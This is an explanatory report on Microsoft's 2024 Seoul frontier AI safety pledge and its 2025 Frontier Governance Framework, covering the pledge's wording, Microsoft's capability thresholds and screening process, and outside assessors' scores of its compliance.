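# Microsoft's Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul Summit

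## What Microsoft promised in Seoul in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft, made to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Paris in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a policy on the severe risks of its most capable models, to state how much risk would be too much, and to hold back any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Microsoft published its resulting policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), in February 2025.

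### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and its weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. AGORA's archived full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), ends with the signatories' own definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because the definition is relative, a model that meets it one year may fall well short two years later without having changed.

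Training has two main stages, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning comes later and usually needs far less computing power: developers train the finished base model further on narrower material, such as a collection of X-ray images, to fit it to a task or to make it safer. FLOPs, short for floating-point operations, are the single steps of arithmetic that all this training takes, and their total gives a rough measure of how large a training run was. (The same letters often stand for operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed and a different thing.)

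A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It centres on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require a stated response once a model reaches them. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a model's risk, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who may use it or protecting its weights against theft.

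### The eight paragraphs

The Seoul commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V commit companies to identifying, assessing and managing risks. Paragraph VI makes them accountable for doing so, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness toward governments and the public. The wording varies a good deal in strength, sometimes within a single sentence.

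| Paragraph | Firm duty | Softer part |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of frontier models across their life, including before deployment | Assess before and during training "as appropriate"; consider internal and outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk; check whether a model has crossed them and how close it is | Thresholds "should" draw on trusted actors, with the home government included "as appropriate", and "should" come with an explanation and specific examples |
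| III | Explain how the company will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights | None |
| IV | Set out a process for models that reach a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | The company itself assesses the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all of the above | This "should" include checks on whether mitigations remain adequate |
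| VI | Adhere to paragraphs I to V; assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | No measure of "sufficient" |
| VII | Report publicly on implementation | Exceptions for information that would raise risk or expose commercial secrets; fuller disclosure to trusted actors "as appropriate" |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and adherence to it | Only "if at all" |

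The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in these paragraphs, in awkward places: it qualifies testing during training, the use of evaluations and, twice, the role of governments. Paragraph VIII is weaker than it first looks, because a company could satisfy it by announcing that it lets no outsider take part. An early Computer Weekly news report, *AI Seoul Summit*, noted that paragraph VII lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm, although they should still share more detail with governments or other trusted bodies. The company also decides whether the harm would be disproportionate.

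Separately from the eight paragraphs, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices. The first is red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack or provoke a model to find its flaws. The companies also committed to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against disloyal insiders to protect unreleased weights, and to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. They would give users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and would report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and what they are fit for. The remaining items are looser: working "toward information sharing", giving priority to research on societal risks, and building AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. An outsider would probably be unable to show that a company had failed to do the last of these.

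The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. That weakness is relevant to the Seoul commitments, which mention protecting weights twice, once among the best practices and once in paragraph III.

### The three central promises

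The promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit is the easiest to check because it has a deadline and results in a public document. The preamble requires the framework to focus on severe risks, and paragraphs I to VIII set out its contents. Companies may change their approach later because the science is young, but they must tell the public what they changed and why. Dropping a safeguard without disclosing it would therefore break the commitment.

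The promise to define thresholds leaves much more to the company. Each signatory sets its own thresholds and may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The text says that the company or outsiders "should" be able to check whether a model has breached the thresholds, that the thresholds "should" align with international agreements the home government has joined, and that they "should" come with an explanation and specific examples. None of these conditions fixes how much risk is too much, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models while each complied with its own framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* described "agreed-upon thresholds" that the companies would define together with governments and others before Paris, but the commitments ask only for input from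 trusted actors. Governments had no common thresholds to offer, and at the end of the summit the UK government announced that 27 nations would work together on developing them.

In the third and most striking promise, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can bring the risk under the threshold. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants in AI Safety* used the term "kill thresholds", which is a little too strong because the promise concerns the risk that remains after mitigation. A company may still release a model capable of helping someone build a weapon if it concludes that the model's refusal training and access limits are good enough. The strength of the promise therefore depends on how strict the threshold is and how honestly the company assesses its safeguards.

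The word "develop" in paragraph IV raises a further difficulty. To stop developing a dangerous model, a company has to learn during development that it is dangerous, which usually means testing before or during training. Paragraph I calls for this testing only "as appropriate". A company that tested only finished models would meet the firm part of paragraph I but could hardly keep the promise in paragraph IV, except by luck.

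### Signatories and legal status

Fifteen other companies signed alongside Microsoft in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere and France's Mistral AI. The East Asian signatories were Samsung Electronics, Naver and China's Zhipu.ai, and the two from the United Arab Emirates were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on the eve of the Paris summit.

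None of the twenty took on a legal obligation. The commitments name no inspector, set no penalty and give nobody the power to demand documents or to overrule a company's reading of its own thresholds. What remains is publicity, and publicity has worked only in part. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Microsoft was one of them, but eight of the twenty signatories were missing from the list. (The European Union and California have since brought some of these practices into their own rules.)

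Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, spoke for the company in the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. He called the commitments "an important acknowledgement of how safety frameworks must help to address risks" at the frontier of AI. He also said that Microsoft's work on responsible AI dates back to 2016 and that the industry must keep adapting its policies to science and to society's expectations. He did not mention thresholds or the promise to hold models back.

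Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who was leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks, but added that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was glad to see companies agree to set out red lines. But Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop told Infosecurity Magazine that the pledge felt like "a classic case of empty promises".

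Recent events gave Bengio's point some support. Four leading developers had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three had not given it that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The magazine asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

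### Microsoft's position in 2024

Most of the well-known signatories trained their own frontier models, but Microsoft mainly used OpenAI's. It had worked with OpenAI since 2019, supplied the Azure supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and built those models into its own products. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks) and capped the size of the models it could train, expressed in FLOPs. The two companies have since lifted the research ban.

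The fullest account of how Microsoft handled frontier risk before Seoul is a statement from October 2023. Ahead of the Bletchley summit, the UK government had asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Microsoft's reply described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and when a model reached one, the board reviewed it before its first release or its later use in products. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The companies had set up this process in 2021 and had used it for several models, including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft did its own review of the model inside the finished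 product, with the product's filters and other safeguards in place.

So Microsoft already had thresholds of a kind when it signed in Seoul. They triggered a review, but the statement did not specify what they were or set any level of risk at which approval would have to be refused. Microsoft may also have bypassed the board at least once. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. This does not strictly contradict Microsoft's statement, since the board may have reviewed the model at another point.

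In the same statement, Microsoft supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable frontier models, with regulators who could check on risks and mitigations. On paper, at least, this went further than the voluntary pledge it made in Seoul seven months later.

### Why "develop" and "deploy" both matter

The pledge covers both the development and the deployment of frontier models. If it had covered only development, it would have required very little of Microsoft in 2024. The definition of frontier AI includes only models that match the most advanced, and Microsoft probably had few or none of its own that qualified, because a contract capped its training. A pledge that covered only deployment would have applied to Microsoft's products in 2024 but left the company free to train any model it liked once the cap was gone.

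The commitments apply to the companies' systems as well as their models, since the text refers to "their frontier AI models and systems". Bengio and colleagues use "system" to mean one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window and content filters, into something people can use. Bing Chat was Microsoft's system in this sense, even though it ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4. On a natural reading, Microsoft had to assess Bing Chat before deploying it and withhold it if the risk was too high, whatever OpenAI had concluded about GPT-4. The commitments arguably also apply when a company fine-tunes another developer's frontier model, because fine-tuning is a stage of development.

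The Seoul commitments fit two of Microsoft's roles less well. First, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where the customer builds the final system and it is not obvious whose model or system is in question. In its White House pledges of July 2023, Microsoft (2023) had already promised to refer Azure customers to OpenAI's own red-teaming results, and it promised independent outside red-teaming only for highly capable models that it might train itself. Second, Microsoft supplied the computers for OpenAI's training runs, and the Seoul commitments place no duty on a company for what others train on its machines.

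### A checklist of testable duties

These are the duties specific enough for an outsider to check against Microsoft's later conduct. The text uses "should" for some points in items 2 and 7.

1. Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025.
2. Set thresholds for intolerable risk that someone can actually test, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples.
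3. Assess every frontier model or system before deployment, and monitor how close it comes to a threshold.
4. Explain how the company chooses and applies mitigations, including security for unreleased weights.
5. Lay down a process for a model that reaches a threshold, including a commitment not to develop or deploy it if mitigations fall short.
6. Assign responsibility and resources for all this inside the company.
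7. Report publicly on implementation, and share with trusted actors, such as the US government, what cannot go public.
8. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.
9. Announce any change of approach publicly, with reasons.
10. Carry out internal and external red-teaming, and publish each model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

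## The framework Microsoft published for the Paris summit in February 2025

Microsoft met the deadline two days early. The change log of its *Frontier Governance Framework* dates the first version to 8 February 2025, and the Paris summit ran from 10 to 11 February. The day in the change log is still in square brackets, and one passage on security appears twice on the same page, so the company may have finished in a hurry. Three of the document's fourteen pages contain the thresholds.

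### What Microsoft reported in Paris

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, led its delegation to the summit and wrote about it a week later in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*. She focused on what should happen next. She mentioned the framework once, as an example of the internal rules that AI labs apply, and did not go through the Seoul commitments. She also said Microsoft would report on its practices under the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary G7 code of conduct for AI developers. It would support ROOST, a new nonprofit that offers free safety tools, and set up a foundation for AI governance with partners including G42.

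OpenAI's report for the same summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, was closer to what the pledge seems to call for. It described OpenAI's work on outside testing, security, published model reports and the labelling of AI-generated images. It included some padding, such as a clean-energy hackathon, but a reader could check it against the Seoul text item by item. Microsoft's nearest equivalent, its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), came out on 15 April, two months after the summit. It restated the framework's main rules, but its questions came from the Hiroshima Process and not from Seoul. The framework therefore had to serve as Microsoft's progress report for the summit.

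### The leading indicator assessment

The 2025 version tracks three capabilities. They are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy, which means doing expert-level work unaided, including AI research. Microsoft does not test every model for these directly. It begins with a screening, the leading indicator assessment, which measures general abilities that it expects to appear before the dangerous ones. Microsoft lists six:

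- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft screens a model if one of its teams is optimising it for frontier capabilities, if the company has another reason to expect such capabilities, or if pre-training took more than 10^26 FLOPs. The compute trigger is unambiguous, but Microsoft admits that computing power is an imperfect guide to ability and plans to revisit the figure as training becomes more efficient. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published a day earlier by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped to found, also recommended compute thresholds only as an initial filter, since some smaller models may be dangerous and some larger ones harmless.

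The screening uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. Microsoft accepts a benchmark only if the best models typically score under 70% on it. This leaves room to measure improvement, since a much better model could barely outscore models already at 97%. The benchmark must also measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets, and it must contain enough prompts to even out random variation in a model's answers. However, Microsoft has to replace its benchmarks as models improve, which makes results from different years hard to compare.

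Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training, after pre-training, and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Testing during training went further than the Seoul commitments strictly required.

General benchmarks are indirect evidence. A model with unremarkable scores in mathematics and coding might be unusually good at virology, and the screening could miss it. Microsoft considers these benchmarks the most useful early indicator available and intends to move toward direct tests of the tracked capabilities. In its Hiroshima report, however, Microsoft conceded that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings".

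### The deeper capability assessment

A model that shows frontier capabilities in the screening goes on to the deeper capability assessment. Microsoft tests for the tracked capabilities themselves, partly by having testers attack the model, and records each method, its result and any doubts about its validity. Testers also have to draw out the most the model can do, because a dangerous model could otherwise look safe. They may fine-tune it for the task, improve its instructions, connect it to tools or set up several AI agents to work together. Their effort should match the resources of the attackers Microsoft has in mind.

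Under the framework, outside experts take part "as appropriate", a phrase also used in the Seoul commitments. At a roundtable during the summit, Crampton said she could count the companies well established in third-party AI testing on one hand, or maybe two, according to *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025). That is a fair reason not to promise outside tests of everything, but Microsoft could still have promised them wherever a qualified tester was available.

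Staff then consider the test results along with safeguards in the final product, social institutions that might stop an attack, and the model's marginal uplift, meaning the help it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. They give each tracked capability a pre-mitigation rating of low, medium, high or critical. The table summarizes the thresholds.

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
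|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Gathers public information; cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or similar attacks by automating some steps, but not execution | Does more complex tasks, including software work worth a few hours; needs a person when complex errors arise or conditions change |
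| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled person in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Does a range of general tasks worth several days and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to beat hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost and greatly speeds it up |

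The ratings in the weapons column depend on how skilled the person is and how new the threat is. Combining the two is sensible, since a model that helps a beginner endangers the public in a different way from one that helps an expert invent something. But the ratings leave out large help to an expert with a known weapon, which is more than the "some assistance" of the medium rating but does not appear under high. The autonomy column has a similar gap between "a few hours" and "multiple days", so it is unclear how to rate a model that can do one full day's work. Microsoft also does not define "meaningful uplift", on which most of the high and critical ratings for weapons and cyberattacks depend.

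### Mitigation, re-testing and the decision

Microsoft may deploy a model with low or medium ratings under its ordinary AI rules. A model with a high or critical rating needs further review and mitigations before deployment.

Security also depends on the rating. Every model that triggers the screening gets baseline protection. For a high rating, Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders. Its examples include encrypting the weights, restricting access to them and hiring people to try to steal them. For a critical rating, it promises the highest level of security but says the necessary methods still need work. These methods will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights.

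Most of the safety measures are familiar. Microsoft trains the model to refuse harmful requests, documents its limits and forbidden uses, watches for abuse and, where appropriate, releases the model to a small group of trusted users first. Staff then test the model again. Every tracked capability must rate low or medium, and if one does not, they try further mitigations.

The "Executive Officers" in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. They receive both sets of ratings and a recommendation based on the claims that mitigations have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. They must also be satisfied that staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. Microsoft then publishes the model's risk classification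 and information about its evaluations, except for details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to disclose.

The framework does not name these officers. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the wider programme, in which Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly, and a board committee receives regular reports. The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously. These are real checks, but everyone with the power to approve or stop a model works for Microsoft or sits on its board.

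### A worked example

Suppose Microsoft trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOPs. This is twice the compute trigger, so the model is screened regardless of how capable Microsoft expects it to be. It scores 68% on the software engineering benchmark, where the best existing models score 55%. Microsoft does not specify how large a jump counts as significant, but its staff would probably consider 13 percentage points enough, so the model goes on to the deeper capability assessment.

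Suppose testers connect a model to a browser, a code editor and office software, and give it varied assignments that would each take a person about three days. The model completes most of them unaided and recovers from its own mistakes. It cannot run AI research from start to finish, so its autonomy rating is high rather than critical. Even if it rates low for weapons and medium for cyberoperations, the high autonomy rating is enough to require the stronger security measures, further review and safety mitigations.

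It is hard to see what those mitigations would be. A model can learn to refuse questions about nerve gas, but customers would buy this one because it can work for three days unaided. Refusal training, documentation and abuse monitoring would leave that ability intact. Microsoft could build a product that stops the model after two hours and waits for a person to approve its work. Staff might then rate the product's autonomy as medium, because Microsoft lets them consider safeguards in the surrounding system. The lower rating would be much less convincing if customers could also access the model directly and build a product without the stop.

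If the officers judge the limit adequate and accept the rest of the recommendation, Microsoft releases the model and repeats the deeper capability assessment at least every six months. If they conclude that no available measure lowers the rating, Microsoft must pause deployment and development.

### Microsoft's reasons

Much of the framework is designed to keep safety work in proportion to risk. Microsoft builds and uses many models that it tunes for speed and low cost, and it sees little point in testing whether each of them could help someone develop nuclear weapons. The screening is meant to identify the few models that warrant such testing, while the company's general AI rules cover the rest. For similar reasons, Microsoft limits the framework to capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leaves more speculative ones to research.

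Microsoft defines the framework's thresholds in words because it considers the science too young for anything stricter and thinks words can adapt to different models. Most of the industry agreed. The Frontier Model Forum explained that aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, whereas AI has no such record. Koessler (2024) argued that numerical limits on risk should play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates become more reliable. Numerical limits are already possible for narrower measures, though. METR quotes xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This rule covers only a small part of the danger, but an outsider with the questions could quickly check whether a model meets it.

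The argument from marginal uplift is more contentious. If a terrorist can learn something from a textbook or a freely downloadable model, withholding it from Microsoft's customers achieves little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) likewise considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model does more than replace existing tools that work about as well. This seems right for any single release, but Microsoft measures against *currently* available tools, including other companies' open-weights models (whose weights anyone can download), and these keep improving. Each new model may then add only a little to the last while the total danger grows. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". In *Evaluating AI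 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly fear that companies which measure risk against competitors could weaken their standards together.

A company can also measure uplift against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's high threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR reproduces it, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers across the industry don't agree on a baseline, and variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. Microsoft's moving baseline is among the more permissive choices, although it is only one consideration in the rating.

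### Testing the design against the pledge

Microsoft did fairly well on the central promise. Seoul required a line beyond which risk is intolerable, and the framework's line is a high or critical rating for any tracked capability after mitigation. Microsoft also commits to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation methods can address it. In practice this is close to the Seoul promise, which also applies only while mitigations fall short, though "pause" sounds milder. Of the twelve companies with published policies, METR counts eight, including Microsoft, that set conditions for halting development.

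Read literally, the clause is stricter than OpenAI's rule at the time, which allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model that still rated high after mitigation as long as the model was not deployed. Microsoft's clause has no such exception. But it also does not specify what rating would require a training run to stop or who would be responsible for stopping it. The Executive Officers' defined task is to approve or reject deployment.

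High and critical ratings carry the same deployment requirement, "further review and mitigations". A critical model's risk must still fall further to reach medium, so the lack of a stricter requirement matters more during development than at deployment. By the time of METR's comparison, OpenAI required safeguards for critical capabilities during development, regardless of its release plans. Microsoft distinguishes the two ratings only by their security requirements, and it admits that the security methods for critical models are immature. It does not state that training must wait until those methods mature, although the pause clause would probably cover this case.

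Microsoft also said little about how it chose its thresholds, although companies should explain this under the Seoul commitments. It credited internal and external experts with advice on the list of tracked capabilities, but it did not mention government input or explain why, for example, it set the autonomy threshold at several days' work.

The framework's most serious problem is in a footnote, which defines frontier capabilities as "a significant jump in performance beyond the existing capability frontier" in one of the six general abilities, or as performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Only models with frontier capabilities have to undergo the deeper capability assessment, which is the only stage at which Microsoft checks for a breach of its thresholds. A model that only equals the best existing models therefore does not have to undergo this assessment, although it counts as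 frontier AI under the Seoul commitments.

If a competitor had released a model with the same benchmark scores a month earlier, the invented Microsoft model would still enter the screening because of its compute and get baseline security. But it would show no jump beyond the frontier, so the framework would not require anyone to find out that it can work unaided for three days, or whether it can help build a weapon. Screening it again six months later would be unlikely to help, because the frontier would probably have moved further ahead. Microsoft could test the model anyway, and Microsoft's general AI rules would still apply.

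A model equal to its rivals adds no new danger only if the rivals' dangerous abilities are already within an attacker's reach. If the rival is a closed model with strong refusal training, an attacker may get very little from it, and an equally capable Microsoft model with weaker safeguards would add a great deal of danger. The deeper capability assessment could detect this because it covers the tools and information actually available to people, while the screening compares only benchmark scores.

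The gap is especially awkward for Microsoft. OpenAI had capped the size of Microsoft's models for years, so Microsoft's first large ones were more likely to catch up with the frontier than to surpass it. It is unclear whether the framework also covers OpenAI's models when Microsoft sells them. Its screening applies to "any model" that Microsoft expects may have frontier capabilities, but elsewhere the text refers to "Microsoft's most advanced models". According to its transparency report, Microsoft reviewed every flagship model that it added to its Azure OpenAI service in 2024, before the framework and its thresholds existed.

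## How outside assessors judged Microsoft's compliance

Outside assessors agree that Microsoft published a safety framework. The most detailed study of its contents rated it exactly at the industry median, which was low. Whether Microsoft follows the framework is much harder to judge from outside, because the assessors worked mainly from public documents.

### Which signatories published a framework

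METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Microsoft among twelve companies with published frameworks. Of the eight signatories not listed, six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had published documents that did not match what the pledge called for. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a policy for severe risks, and Samsung had written a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

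METR does not endorse the documents in its index, and its longer comparison of the twelve policies describes their common features without scoring them. Microsoft's inclusion in the index shows that it kept its promise to publish a policy, but a much weaker document could also have been included.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, gave letter grades to the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It assessed their written policies and, where it had evidence, how they carried them out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge.

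The Midas Project's announcement of these results, dated 19 February 2025, does not give Microsoft's grade, but it cannot have been higher than B-. An F is unlikely, because exactly six of the original sixteen companies are missing from METR's index, and the Fs probably went to them. It is less clear whether Microsoft was one of the ten companies that fell short. If the ten included all six companies without a framework, they also included four that had one. The announcement names only two of those four, Meta and xAI, so Microsoft could be one of the others.

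The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, and its announcement mentions Microsoft in this criticism. The complaint is fair in Microsoft's case, because Microsoft does not define "meaningful uplift". But a single letter grade does not identify which wording a company needs to change.

### SaferAI's method

Stelling and colleagues are much more specific. Their study for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and gives a reason for each of the 780 marks. The criteria belong to four dimensions:

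- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it turns that into thresholds.
- Risk treatment covers mitigations, and checks on whether they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who oversees them.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not address, 50% for decent detail with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

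The study does not state which version of Microsoft's framework it scored, but its quotations and page numbers match the 2025 version. For example, it cites page 11 for the weapons thresholds and page 12 for the cyber thresholds, the pages where they appear in that version. The scores therefore do not reflect the February 2026 revision.

| Dimension | Microsoft | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
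|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark on every criterion. Because the four dimensions count equally, Microsoft's total is the average of its four scores: (7 + 13 + 28 + 25) ÷ 4 = 18.25, or 18% rounded. That ties it with Amazon for sixth place, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind.

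### Where Microsoft lost marks

Microsoft shares last place on risk identification with Cohere and Naver. It scored 13% for covering known risks, 0% for looking for unknown ones and 5% for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. Coverage of known risks and risk modelling each count for 40% of the risk identification score, and the search for unknown risks counts for 20%.

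Microsoft does not explain why its framework leaves out manipulation and the risk that people lose control of an AI system. It describes no procedure for discovering new kinds of risk before deployment and, unlike Meta and xAI, publishes no threat scenarios. Microsoft did earn 50% for stating that it assesses how severe and likely various risks are and then prioritizes the worst.

On risk analysis, Stelling and colleagues wanted Microsoft to state how much harm it would accept and at what probability. They also wanted it to name the benchmarks it uses for screening and publish the scores that trigger closer testing. Microsoft received 25% for defining thresholds in words and 10% for defining them in numbers.

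These criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Microsoft could reasonably object that nobody yet knows how to calculate such probabilities for AI. All twelve companies scored 0% for stating a risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, so Microsoft's zero there probably reflects the state of the science more than carelessness. Stelling and colleagues call their own benchmark aspirational.

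The objection is weaker for governance, where the peer ceiling is 75%. Companies have had risk committees and external auditors for a long time, so a young science is no reason to lack them. But the ceiling may still make the industry look better than it is. Some of the best marks belong to companies that don't build the most capable models, and a strict promise is easy to make if its conditions are unlikely ever to arise. G42's governance score of 38% also needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as disclosed in the study.

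### Where Microsoft did well

Microsoft scored 49% for its security measures, second to Amazon's 74%. The assessors gave it credit for tying specific protections to a high risk rating. Microsoft also scored 75% each for matching its testers' efforts to the resources of likely attackers and for repeating its assessments every six months.

Microsoft's measures against misuse of a released model scored 25%. The framework lists such measures but does not specify which apply to which rating or capability. A model that is dangerous because it helps hackers may need different safeguards from one that can automate AI research.

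In governance, Microsoft had the highest score of any company for describing its structure (90%), making specific ranks of executives responsible for risk (75%, although it names no individuals) and internal audit (50%). It scored 0% for a management risk committee, a committee that advises management on risk, and procedures to follow after an incident.

Some of those zeros may be unfair to Microsoft. The study covers only the frameworks, and Microsoft described its Responsible AI Council in a separate report. The council would probably have earned some credit as a risk committee. Still, readers would expect to find out in the framework who can stop a dangerous model, and Microsoft could have mentioned the council there in one sentence.

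### Marks that bear on the Seoul commitments

SaferAI's criteria include some things the Seoul commitments do not require, such as a risk committee and a numerical risk tolerance, so a low score does not by itself mean that Microsoft broke its pledge. Several other criteria resemble paragraphs of the pledge, and Microsoft's scores on those are more relevant to compliance than its total.

| Seoul paragraph | Closest criterion in the study | Microsoft | Highest company |
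|---|---|---|---|
| II: set thresholds | Thresholds defined in words for every risk | 25% | 50% |
| II: input from trusted actors | Public consultation or regulators' guidance on acceptable risk | 0% | 10% |
| III: explain mitigations, including security | Security measures precisely defined | 75% | 90% |
| IV: halt if mitigations fall short | Policy to put development on hold | 25% | 50% |
| V: check that mitigations stay adequate | Monitoring of mitigations | 4% | 43% |
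| VI: assign responsibility | Clearly defined owners of each risk | 75% | 75% |
| VII: report publicly | Sharing of evaluation results | 75% | 90% |
| VIII: explain the part outsiders play | External auditors | 10% | 90% |

Microsoft did well on security, responsibility and openness. Its worst result against a competitor is the 4% for monitoring mitigations. Microsoft retests a model after adding safeguards, but its framework does not describe continuing checks on whether those safeguards still work months later, when users have had time to find ways around them. The abuse monitoring it promises could reveal some failures. Under paragraph V, a company's investment only "should" include such checks, so the omission is a weakness and not a clear breach.

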